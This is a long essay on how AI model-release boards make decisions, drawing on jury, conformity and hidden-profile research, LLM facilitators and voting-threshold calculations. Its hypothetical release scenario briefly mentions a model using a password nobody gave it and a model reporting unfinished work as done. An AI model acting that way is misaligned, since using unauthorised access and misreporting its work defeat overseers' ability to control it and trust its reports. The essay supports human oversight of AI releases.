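These private doubts help reconcile the jury findings with Asch's. His subject could already see the right answer, and an ally only had to make it easier to say so. A lone juror usually faces people who believe what they voted for, and courage doesn't change their minds. A lone dissenter is most effective when other members privately share the doubt.

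Suppose three of the seven members of an AI board privately doubt that a model is safe. If none of them speaks, the board approves the release seven to none. If one objects and the other two then feel able to join, the vote is four to three. The release still passes, but the majority had to answer three people, and one more change of mind would have stopped it. If only one member has doubts, the vote is six to one and the objection probably achieves little.

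A dissenter who loses can also change what the group talks about. Butera and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which members communicated more with the person who disagreed, mainly to bring that person back into line. In Waters and Hans's survey, holdouts rated the time and effort spent on persuasion at 6.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 among jurors in the majority. Arguing more doesn't necessarily mean arguing better, but arguments do seem to influence jurors. Devine and colleagues describe a 1984 mock-jury experiment in which two members of a two-thirds majority sometimes argued for the other side. Jurors' opinions followed the number of arguments they heard for each verdict, not the number of people who started on each side. Majorities may therefore win largely because they have more people to make arguments.

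### One skeptic or two

This evidence favors seating at least two people on an AI oversight body who are inclined to question a release. Asch's subjects rarely gave in while they had an ally, the minority in Moscovici's 1969 experiment was a pair, and two dissenters on a six-person jury did far better than one. Two skeptics can also produce more arguments, and one remains if the other is absent or has to withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

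A lone judge can shift a panel's decisions, but a company adviser who has no life tenure, access to the record or higher court to turn to is closer to Asch's subject. Butera and colleagues also cite a 1979 study in which consistent dissenters had less influence in close-knit groups, especially when the group could easily reject them. A second skeptic is therefore most useful where the first has little protection.

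The two dissenters need not agree about everything. Asch's most extreme dissenter helped the subject resist the majority while rejecting the subject's answer too, so a member worried about hacking may make it easier for another to speak up about loss of control. To win the vote, though, both have to want the same decision. Their dissent also has to be sincere. When a partner went over to the majority, Asch's subjects conformed about as much as if they had never had a partner. This is a reason to doubt skeptics whom management has picked for being agreeable, and devil's advocates who drop the role when the vote comes.

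OpenAI's safety committee may already have such a pair in Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, its two members who sit only on the nonprofit's board, but outsiders don't know whether the two see the same risks.

A second dissenter makes deadlock more likely. Of the six-person juries, 14% hung with one dissenter and 35% with two. Most juries must be unanimous or nearly so. A board that decides by simple majority would not hang in this way, though its meetings might well run longer.

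### Written views before the discussion

Seating two skeptics achieves little if neither knows that the other has doubts. In a 1995 experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, six-person mock juries began with four members for a death sentence and two against. Juries that deliberated together from the start usually chose death. Others first met in groups of three, with both opponents in the same group, so each learned that the other agreed before the full jury met. Those juries never chose death, and most of them hung.

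Written views can serve the same purpose without splitting the board. Before a meeting, each member could send the secretary their estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe, along with their main reason, and the secretary could then circulate all the responses at once. Nobody would have to guess who else was worried or adjust an estimate to match a colleague's.

The order of voting changed the acquittal rate by up to 14 percentage points in experiments with evenly split six-person mock juries. When jurors voted one at a time and heard each other's votes, the jury acquitted 75% of the time if the jurors for acquittal voted first and 61% of the time if the jurors for conviction did. When everyone voted at once, the figure was 69%. The evidence and the initial split were the same in each case.

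Outside experts on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees vote on new drugs and medical devices. They used to announce their votes in turn, but the FDA changed this procedure, citing research on the risk of "momentum" in sequential voting. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) reported that the agency recommended simultaneous votes by show of hands, cards or written ballot. It rejected secret ballots because it wanted people to know which expert held which opinion. An AI board could also have its members vote simultaneously, so that they don't influence each other's votes, and then disclose how each member voted.

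Devine and colleagues suspect that when a jury opens with a vote, it splits into camps sooner and puts more pressure on the smaller one, while starting with the evidence gives like-minded members time to find each other. That is a reason to collect members' probability estimates and reasons before the meeting and leave the vote until the end, though no study has yet tested this on an AI board.

### Who speaks first

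Simultaneous voting doesn't undo the influence of the discussion before it. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined FDA panel meetings with split votes on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once.

The result makes more sense if early speakers win over enough colleagues to form the majority, leaving late speakers who disagree too little time to do the same. If late speakers had just copied early ones, they would have been in the majority more often. The study covered only one panel and did not test whether the early speakers' seniority matters.

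The evidence on seniority comes mainly from jury forepersons, who tend to have higher social status than other jurors and do 25% to 35% of the talking. Devine and colleagues report a correlation of 0.44 between the damages a foreperson favored before deliberation and the amount the jury awarded. No study they reviewed found that forepersons had outsized influence on who was found liable. In one set of mock juries, the first juror's change of side predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did.

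A rule that senior members speak last would be easy to adopt, though none of this evidence proves that they should. The case for it is stronger in a company than in a jury, because an employee on a release board may need the senior person's approval for a promotion, whereas jurors go home after the trial. A senior member who knows something the others need, such as how a safeguard failed in an earlier model, can present the facts at the start and withhold their opinion of the release until everyone else has given theirs.

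## When disagreement makes decisions more accurate

Including a judge from the other party makes a panel's decisions more moderate, and having an ally helps a dissenter hold out, but neither finding shows that the group decides better. Since the 1980s, many researchers have tested accuracy with the hidden profile, a decision problem whose best answer is known to the researchers but which group members can identify only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

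### A release decision with hidden facts

Three reviewers are deciding whether to release a model. All three know that it scored below the company's danger threshold on a biology test and that its safeguards withstood a week of attacks. Each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. The first, a virologist, noticed that the biology test left out the hardest steps. The second, a security engineer, read a log in which the model used a password nobody had given it. The third heard from a trial customer that the model reported finishing work it hadn't done.

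Without any of these facts, each reviewer would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the facts are independent, and each reassuring fact halves the odds while each worrying one doubles them. A reviewer who knows two reassuring facts and one worrying one would put the odds at 1 to 8, or 11%. If the board holds any model with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe, the threshold worked out earlier, all three reviewers vote to release. If they shared all five facts, they would put the odds at 1 to 2, or 33%, and should hold the model.

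The reviewers vote unanimously for the wrong decision, though each reasoned correctly. Averaging their estimates doesn't help, because all three are 11%. Collecting written estimates before the meeting wouldn't reveal the problem either, unless the reviewers also wrote down the strongest fact against their own view.

In ordinary conversation, a fact everyone knows is more likely to come up than a fact only one person knows. If three reviewers each independently have a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 88%, while a fact known to only one comes up half the time. If each reviewer alone knows one worrying fact, all three of those facts come up only 13% of the time.

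### Students choosing a president

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, though the group together still had all the information. Only 18% of those groups chose A, even though the researchers had warned members that their information might differ. Discussion didn't correct the bias, and slightly fewer members preferred A afterwards than before.

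Stasser and Titus used "best" to mean only the option that the group's combined information favored. A board could pool everything its members know and still release a dangerous model because nobody had run the right test.

Later work confirmed the basic result. *Consilience* (2026) summarizes a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups discussed substantially more shared than unshared information and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full facts. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), three-person groups tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality. People at a release meeting who spend an hour going over the same reassuring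 test results may therefore be no better informed at the end.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the case for A, so in some groups they gave two members information favoring B and two members information favoring C. Of these groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of groups whose members all had information favoring B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every group that chose A despite the hidden facts had started with at least two members who already preferred him.

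### Disagreement when nobody is right

The 1985 experiment was meant to create disagreement by giving participants different information, but this only partly worked. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) instead asked students which of four airline pilots they would hire, then put them into groups of three according to their answers. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But the rivals looked better from any one member's information.

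| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, though that result is only just statistically significant and about three-quarters of those groups still failed. Having one member who was right helped much more. Some of that advantage may come from that member's ability, since someone who picks the best pilot from misleading information may also be a better judge of pilots.

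The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. One group that agreed from the start mentioned no facts at all. Groups that split two to one did as well as groups with three different favorites. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which groups with a lone dissenter found the best answer only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for groups in which all three members disagreed. Because there were only three options, groups in which everyone disagreed always included someone who was right.

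These percentages don't apply directly to a vote on whether to release a model. When the only choices are release or hold and members disagree, someone must be right. The 26% figure is relevant only if the board has other options, such as a limited release or another month of testing. The experiment also included no groups in which two members were right and the dissenter was wrong, which is fairly common on boards. A company therefore can't use the 62% figure to estimate how often listening to a dissenter will improve its decisions.

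If a board's members have seen different evidence, their immediate agreement is a weak sign that a release is safe. Before a vote, the chair could ask each member for a fact that the others may not have seen.

### Devil's advocates and red teams

When nobody objects, the chair can assign someone to play devil's advocate. That person argues a position because it was assigned to them, whereas an authentic dissenter believes it.

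Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that separates sincere dissent from devil's advocacy. Participants discussed a compensation case with other people whose arguments the researchers had written beforehand. One of these people argued for a higher award than the rest, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both versions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

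Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. In their own experiment, authentic dissent did better than devil's advocacy on the quantity and quality of solutions people produced, even when participants knew that the advocate really held the assigned position. Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

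More and better ideas don't guarantee a correct decision. When a board agrees, it has no authentic dissenter, so its choice is between an assigned critic and none. Assigned critics do fairly well in that comparison. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews finding that devil's advocacy and similar techniques improve group decisions, although some of the improvement may come from the structure these techniques impose. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on a hidden profile than groups that talked freely, but the benefit may be smaller when the facts are more deeply hidden. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that a formal advocacy procedure led groups to discuss more information, both shared and unshared.

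The objection about sincerity applies least to a red team, a group assigned to attack a system and find its weaknesses. If an engineer who privately thinks a model is safe gets it to write working malware, colleagues can check the result by repeating the attack, so the engineer's beliefs don't matter. A company without sincere critics will probably gain more from assigning people to look for failures than from assigning them to argue. The company still has to make sure that the red team's findings reach every member of the board.

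### The cost to the team

The devil's advocates in *Uncovering hidden profiles* also caused more personal conflict, which the study warns may make a good decision harder to carry out. An AI board relies on other people to carry out its decisions. If it puts a model on hold, the product team has to keep the model offline and find and fix the fault. Team members who feel humiliated by the board may do this badly.

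Two meta-analyses of research on teams, by De Dreu and Weingart (2003) and by de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), found that disagreement about the task doesn't reliably raise a team's performance. The hidden-profile results can still be right, because in those experiments the group always had enough information to find the answer and its members never had to work together again. Teams at work may also disagree because a project is already failing, which would make disagreement look more harmful than it is.

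According to MacBride (2015), Lindred Greer of Stanford recommends a constructive, careful devil's advocate, so that colleagues hear the objection without experiencing it as a conflict. That is good advice for most meetings, but a safety objection also has to be plain enough to write down.

### AI advisers that argue back

An AI model is a tempting choice for devil's advocate because disagreeing can't hurt its career or its relationships with colleagues. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an early test by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model that challenged groups' conclusions improved their risk predictions under some conditions.

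The most encouraging newer result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three people worked on a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. In some groups, a language model summarized the chat, prompted quiet members and offered an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The model wasn't given the candidates' ratings or the right answer. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the model and 32.6% of those without it. The rate was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

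It is impossible to tell how much of this came from the model playing devil's advocate, because it did all three jobs in the same discussions. Groups also counted as successful only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously for some candidate. The model may therefore have helped partly by persuading a last holdout after the others had found the answer.

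Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found no such gain. In their experiment, 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had a language model that encouraged everyone to share what they knew but did not itself argue. These groups brought up about three more facts than groups without help, but 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. In 63% of the groups with the model, the facts that members mentioned were enough to favor the best city, which means that many of these groups chose wrongly despite having the evidence they needed.

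The two studies used different models and asked them to do different things, but the groups' starting points may matter more. Alsobay and colleagues gave every member information favoring the same wrong city, whereas in the hiring task each member's information favored a different candidate. The hiring groups therefore had reasons to disagree before the model wrote anything, and Schulz-Hardt's results suggest that this alone would make the problem easier. An AI board whose members all lean towards release would more closely resemble the groups choosing a city.

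Seniority creates another difficulty. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option. The groups chose the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Juniors were more satisfied with the decision when a language model posted its own counterarguments. In a similar study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior felt less alone when a model argued the other side, though the model's effect on decisions was subtle.

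In another version, juniors could privately send the model an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. This was supposed to protect them, but their rating of how safe they felt fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale. They watched the seniors disregard their arguments. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either version improved decisions. But it suggests that a company shouldn't route employees' safety concerns through a chatbot to hide who raised them, because the concerns may carry less weight without the employee's name.

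### Minority views in groups of models

Researchers can run all-AI groups many times, so they can vary the amount of dissent more finely than with people. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested 15 models on them. A single model with all the facts answered correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups whose members each held part of the facts did so 30.1% of the time.

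Li and colleagues then told some members of four-model groups to dissent, on a smaller set of tasks. One dissenter raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49% but cut that of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 89% to 31%, apparently because the Gemini groups were already sharing facts well and the dissenter disrupted this. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the percentages are out of date, but the opposite effects are a reason not to prescribe the same amount of dissent for every group.

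A change in procedure worked more consistently. For two rounds, each model shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 80% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17% to 73%. Because every member has to criticize the leading option, nobody has to volunteer to dissent. A human board could try the same procedure in an afternoon, though nobody has shown that its accuracy would improve as much.

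AI models also don't reliably keep to assigned roles. In *Can AI agents make law* (2026), six AI agents debated the provisions of a constitution, with one assigned to be the opponent. The opponent voted against between 0% and 94% of provisions, depending on which model played it. *When Roles Fail* (2026) reports that models assigned to defend a political statement tend to abandon the role when a fact contradicts the statement, while models assigned to criticize keep to theirs better. A company that appoints an AI critic should therefore first test it on past releases whose outcomes are known, to see whether it objects more to the ones that turned out badly.

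Models also conform to each other's answers. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested four fairly small models on factual questions after three scripted peers had given the same wrong answer, and the models adopted that answer between 8% and 90% of the time. The researchers then examined the internal representations of the models that had conformed. A model that had changed its answer about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands might still represent Spain internally, although nobody had mentioned Spain. This resembles the private doubts of jurors who vote with the majority, but it shows only that a premise remained, not that the model held a belief. Several AI reviewers can therefore give the same answer even when their reasoning differs.

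A single ally kept most of Asch's subjects from conforming, but it helps language models less. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), small models facing seven peers gave in 27.8% of the time without an ally and 29.2% with one. They largely stopped giving in only as allies approached a majority. Large models gave in 7.1% of the time without an ally and 6.0% with one.

In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions and ended in a two-to-one split on 39% of them. The lone model was right in about a quarter of those splits, though this rate depends on the questions. Always siding with the lone model would therefore have been a mistake, but always ignoring it meant rejecting the correct answer in those cases. Asking another language model to read the debate and pick the winner gave worse results than following the majority, probably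 because the judge was prone to the same errors as the majority.

A simple statistical program did better. It used features of the debate, such as whether the lone model had kept its position and offered new evidence, and it was right in 81% of the cases where it changed the outcome. That figure is probably a little high, since He and colleagues tuned the program's threshold on the same questions. Still, a chair can apply the result after a split vote by checking whether the dissenter has added a fact that the majority hasn't answered.

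## How many votes should block a release

If argument doesn't settle a disagreement, the board has to vote, and the blocking threshold is the number of objections needed to hold a model. Given the same test results, a five-person board will hold more safe models and release fewer unsafe ones if one member can stop a release than if three have to agree. Once a company has judged how much worse releasing an unsafe model is than holding a safe one, it can work out which threshold to use.

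### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how often a majority gets a yes-or-no question right. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that one voter's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

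P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. Condorcet's theorem is that this total rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of five and 92% in a group of eleven.

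The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most come out right. If each voter is right less than half the time, the coin is biased towards error, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When voters are right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time in a group of five and 25% in a group of eleven.

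### Shared briefings and shared incentives

An AI board will rarely meet the independence assumption, even with a secret ballot. Secrecy stops members from copying each other's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes if they have something in common, such as the evidence they saw. If management's briefing leaves out a failed test, five members who read it separately, discuss it with nobody and vote in secret are still all likely to make the same mistake.

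Shared incentives can have the same effect. The encyclopedia's examples of outside influences on judgment are noise and heat, which affect everyone in a room at once. A launch date could similarly affect a whole board. If all the members hold company stock, or all know that a rival released its model last week, they may read an ambiguous test result more favorably than they otherwise would.

We could try to make the theorem apply by taking the briefing as given. One member's mistake then gives no further information about another's, so the independence assumption holds again. But if the briefing is misleading, each member may be right less than half the time, which violates the competence assumption. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between the two assumptions. It concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable than smaller ones, but that even a huge group isn't infallible.

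### One board, five thresholds

The theorem treats all mistakes alike, but a release board needs to count unsafe releases and false holds separately. Suppose a five-member board reviews models, one in ten of which is unsafe. Each member flags an unsafe model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2. Assume for now that the members judge independently and vote to hold whatever they flag.

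| Votes needed to hold | Unsafe models held | Safe models held | Unsafe releases per 1,000 models | False holds per 1,000 models | Best of the five if an unsafe release is this many times as harmful as a false hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 67.2% | 0.2 | 605 | More than 130 |
| Two | 96.9% | 26.3% | 3 | 236 | About 14 to 130 |
| Three | 83.7% | 5.8% | 16 | 52 | About 1.5 to 14 |
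| Four | 52.8% | 0.7% | 47 | 6 | About 0.16 to 1.5 |
| Five | 16.8% | 0.03% | 83 | 0.3 | Less than 0.16 |

The last column follows from asking what changes when the board lowers its threshold by one vote. Going from three votes to two makes a difference only to models that exactly two members flag. Among 1,000 models, that is about 13 unsafe ones and 184 safe ones. The lower threshold therefore prevents 13 unsafe releases and adds 184 false holds, which is worthwhile if an unsafe release is at least 184 / 13, or about 14, times as harmful. In general, a threshold of k votes beats one of k + 1 when

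U / F > (0.9 × probability that exactly k members flag a safe model) / (0.1 × probability that exactly k members flag an unsafe one),

where U is the harm from an unsafe release and F the harm from a false hold.

If an unsafe release is 4 times as harmful as a false hold, as in one of the earlier examples, the board should require three votes to block a release. If it is 99 times as harmful, two votes are best. In the first case, letting a single vote block a release would do more harm than releasing everything. If each false hold counts as 1 unit of harm and each unsafe release as 4, a threshold of one produces about 606 units of harm per 1,000 models, compared with 400 for releasing everything and about 117 for a threshold of three.

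The answer also depends on how common unsafe models are. If only one in a hundred is unsafe, the cutoffs in the last column become eleven times as high, and three votes are best for ratios from about 16 to 153. A board that reviews minor updates could reasonably require more votes for a hold than one that reviews only a company's most capable new models.

The best threshold also depends on the board's size, because a larger board has more people who might raise a false alarm. With nine members of the same ability, a threshold of two would hold 56% of safe models instead of 26%. At a harm ratio of 99, the best threshold for this board would be three.

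### What correlated votes do to the numbers

Suppose now that the five members judge independently on half of the models, but on the other half they all rely on one briefing and vote identically. When they vote identically, together they flag an unsafe model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2, so each member is as accurate as before.

| Votes needed to hold | Unsafe releases per 1,000 models if members judge independently | Unsafe releases per 1,000 if half the votes follow one briefing |
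|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 15 |
| Two | 3 | 17 |
| Three | 16 | 23 |

Even if one vote can block a release, 15 unsafe models now get through. For most of these, the briefing misled every member, so nobody objects and no voting threshold can stop them. To catch them, the company would have to give at least one member a different source of information, such as direct access to the test logs.

Unanimous approval also becomes much weaker evidence of safety. When members judge independently, a model that nobody flags has a 0.08% chance of being unsafe. If the whole board follows one briefing in half of its votes, that chance rises to 2.9%. A model with one flag is then safer, at 0.8%, because a lone objection occurs only when members judge for themselves, and the other four found nothing wrong. The example exaggerates this effect, since real boards don't switch between copying a briefing completely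 and ignoring it.

Pressure to launch is different because it makes every member less likely to object. Suppose it lowers the chance that a member flags an unsafe model from 0.7 to 0.4 and a safe one from 0.2 to 0.05. A threshold of three votes would then stop only 32% of unsafe models instead of 84%. A threshold of two would stop 66% of unsafe models and hold 2% of safe ones. At a harm ratio of 4, the best threshold falls from three to two. Lowering the threshold can therefore offset some of the members' reluctance to object, but it does very little to correct for a misleading briefing.

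### Voting against your own evidence

The calculations so far assume that members vote to hold the models they have flagged. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued that a careful voter might not. A vote matters only if it changes the outcome, so a voter should consider how the others must have voted for that to happen. If all twelve jurors must agree to convict, one juror's vote matters only when the other eleven have voted to convict. A juror who leans towards acquittal may conclude that the other eleven probably noticed signs of guilt, and vote to convict.

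The same reasoning applies to an AI board on which a single objection holds a release. With a harm ratio of 4, the board should hold any model with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe. A member who has flagged the model knows that their objection changes the outcome only if the other four vote to release. If those four are voting honestly, the model has one flag and four clearances, so its chance of being unsafe is 0.8%. The member should therefore vote to release it.

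If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would ever object, and four votes for release would no longer be evidence of anything. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting that no member could improve on alone. Here the members who flag a model object with some probability s, which solves

(1/9) × (0.7/0.2) × ((1 − 0.7s) / (1 − 0.2s))⁴ = 1/4.

The equation sets the odds that the model is unsafe, given one member's flag and four votes to release, equal to the odds at which holding and releasing do equal expected harm. Solving it gives a probability of about 0.2 that a member who thinks a model is unsafe will object.

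In this equilibrium the board releases 47% of unsafe models and holds 19% of safe ones. With a threshold of three votes, it would release 16% and hold 6%, so the veto makes both errors more common. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's paper became famous for this result, which challenged the belief that requiring a unanimous jury protects innocent defendants.

With a threshold of three votes, members have no reason to vote against their own evidence. A member's vote changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four have flagged the model. If the member's own evidence is a third flag, the chance of danger is 40%, so the member should vote to hold. Otherwise the chance is 7%, so the member should vote to release.

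Members who hold back objections under a veto are partly correcting for a rule that is too strict for the harms involved, so they need not be timid or disloyal. If they all voted honestly, the board's decisions would cause 606 units of harm per 1,000 models. Strategic voting reduces that to about 354, still three times the harm under a three-vote threshold. When an unsafe release is 99 times as harmful as a false hold, a single veto is much closer to the right rule, and a member with a flag objects about 97% of the time.

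Few directors will solve that equation before a meeting, but they often reason more crudely that if everyone else seems satisfied, they must have missed something. *Pivotal Voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) examined another pressure on voters. When a group might fail to decide, the chance to cast the deciding vote can sway people towards outcomes that conflict with their own conclusions. On a board that needs four votes and has three, the member who could cast the fourth may feel that pressure most.

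### What discussion changes

The basic model of strategic voting also leaves out communication between jurors. Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), added it, along with the possibility of a mistrial. Much of the problem can disappear once members can talk.

Suppose two of our five members have flagged a model, and all five agree that an unsafe release is 4 times as harmful as a false hold. If they share their findings honestly, they will all put the chance of danger at 7%, below their 20% limit, and vote unanimously for release. With three flags, they would all put it at 40% and vote to hold. In both cases, the decision is the same under a majority, supermajority or veto rule.

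Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), with groups of three and six. Under unanimity, a large share of participants voted against their own evidence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But contrary to the prediction, groups made the equivalent of a wrongful conviction less often under unanimity than under majority rule. Strategic voting therefore doesn't always make unanimity as harmful as the theory suggests.

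*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different outcomes. When participants could talk freely before voting, the differences were much smaller and groups made better decisions under every rule. Participants generally revealed what they knew, and some groups had members with conflicting interests.

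An AI board shouldn't rely too heavily on discussion to remove the differences between voting rules. Laboratory participants play for small sums and give up very little by talking freely. When experimenters make communication costly, the differences return, because people keep talking a lot only under unanimity. Board members are closer to this second group, since they have a launch date and other jobs.

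Members may also disagree about how harmful an unsafe release is compared with a false hold, and sharing evidence won't fix that. Suppose the five members think it is 2, 4, 10, 50 and 200 times as harmful. They would want to hold any model whose chance of being unsafe exceeds 33%, 20%, 9%, 2% and 0.5% respectively. Even if they all agree that a model has a 7% chance of being unsafe, three will vote to release it and two to hold it.

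In that case, the voting rule determines whose limit the board applies. Under a simple majority, the middle member's limit applies, and the board holds any model above 9%. If two votes can hold a release, the limit is the second most cautious member's, 2%. If one vote can, it is the most cautious member's, 0.5%. A company that gives every member a veto and seats one extremely cautious person applies that person's view of harm to every release, perhaps without meaning to.

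Disagreement about harm can also make the discussion less honest. Coughlan showed that when members know they want different things, they have reason to misreport their evidence in a non-binding straw vote. The member with the 2% limit might claim a worry they don't have, while a member with the 33% limit might keep quiet about a real one. A board can reduce this problem by asking members for evidence their colleagues can check, such as a test log, as well as their opinions.

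### Juries that don't need everyone

Real groups also talk differently depending on how many votes they need. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members vote for one option. In the model, stricter voting rules and more diverse preferences both lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Majority rule is also more vulnerable to impatient members. On a board of five, three impatient members can end the discussion under majority rule, but if a release takes four votes, they have to convince another member first.

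Mock juries fit this fairly well. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington studied 69 of them for *Inside the Jury* (1983). According to the summary in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005), juries that didn't need unanimity were more likely to vote within the first ten minutes, and then voted often until they had a verdict. Juries that needed unanimity put off the first vote, discussed the evidence more thoroughly and rated their own deliberations as more serious. In several other experiments, juries that didn't need unanimity talked for less time and hung less often. Juries in mock-jury research for the Scottish Government took 45 minutes on average, and those that had to be unanimous took substantially longer than those that didn't.

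More thorough discussion is useful only if it can change the result. In 13 of the 69 juries that Hastie and colleagues studied, the outcome differed from the verdict the initial majority had favored, and only four of those 13 juries hung. Discussion played a larger role than Kalven and Zeisel's interviews suggested, perhaps because these jurors could choose among four verdicts. An AI board that can also choose a limited release or a month of further testing may likewise gain more from discussion.

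Mock jurors know that their verdicts have no consequences, but Diamond and colleagues studied real juries. The Arizona Supreme Court let them film the deliberations of 50 civil juries between 1998 and 2001. Each jury had eight members and needed six votes for a verdict. Thirty-three juries reached unanimous verdicts anyway, one hung, and the other 16 reached verdicts that at least one juror opposed.

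On 37 of the 50 juries, someone mentioned before the verdict that six votes were enough. It came up in the first ten minutes on 6 of the 16 juries that ended with holdouts, compared with 6 of the 33 that ended in agreement. Juries that split early may have had more reason to bring up the rule, but on some of them the majority plainly used it to end an argument. One foreperson asked the bailiff whether a juror who disagreed could go home. When the bailiff said no, the foreperson told the juror, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you." On another jury, the foreperson signed a verdict she disagreed with because the others had enough votes without hers.

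Even so, the outvoted jurors spoke as much on average as the others, and Hastie and colleagues had found the same. Under a majority rule, therefore, a small minority generally still speaks, but the others can decide without answering it.

Holdout jurors sometimes raised points that the majority needed to answer. Diamond and colleagues found no holdout whose position rested on a misremembered fact or a misunderstanding of the law. In one case, the majority cleared a property owner because he hadn't believed that his site was dangerous. The lone holdout correctly pointed out that under the judge's instructions his belief didn't matter. Once the majority saw that it had enough votes, it stopped discussing the instruction, and nobody asked the judge. An AI board could make the same mistake with its own charter if a majority can vote before anyone has checked what the charter requires.

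The judges in these trials also recorded how they would have ruled. In the cases with holdouts, they agreed with the majority in eight and with the holdouts in six. When the jury was unanimous, they agreed with it about 80% of the time. Nobody knows who was right in any of these cases, and close cases produce more disagreement both among jurors and between judge and jury. But the judges sided with holdouts often enough that it is hard to justify a voting rule on the grounds that holdouts are cranks who waste everyone's time.

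### Four rules for a board of five

| Rule | Who must persuade whom | Members management must win over to be sure of a release |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | An objector must persuade two colleagues | Three |
| Supermajority of four to release | Supporters of release must persuade all but one member | Four |
| Two-member hold | An objector must persuade one colleague | Four |
| Single veto | Everyone else must persuade the objector | Five |

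A simple majority suits a board when releasing an unsafe model does about as much harm as blocking a safe one, or up to about 14 times as much in the example above. Its main weakness is that three members who already agree don't have to persuade the other two. How well it works also depends heavily on who chose the members. If two of the five never object, the other three must all flag a model to stop it, and the board catches only 34% of unsafe models.

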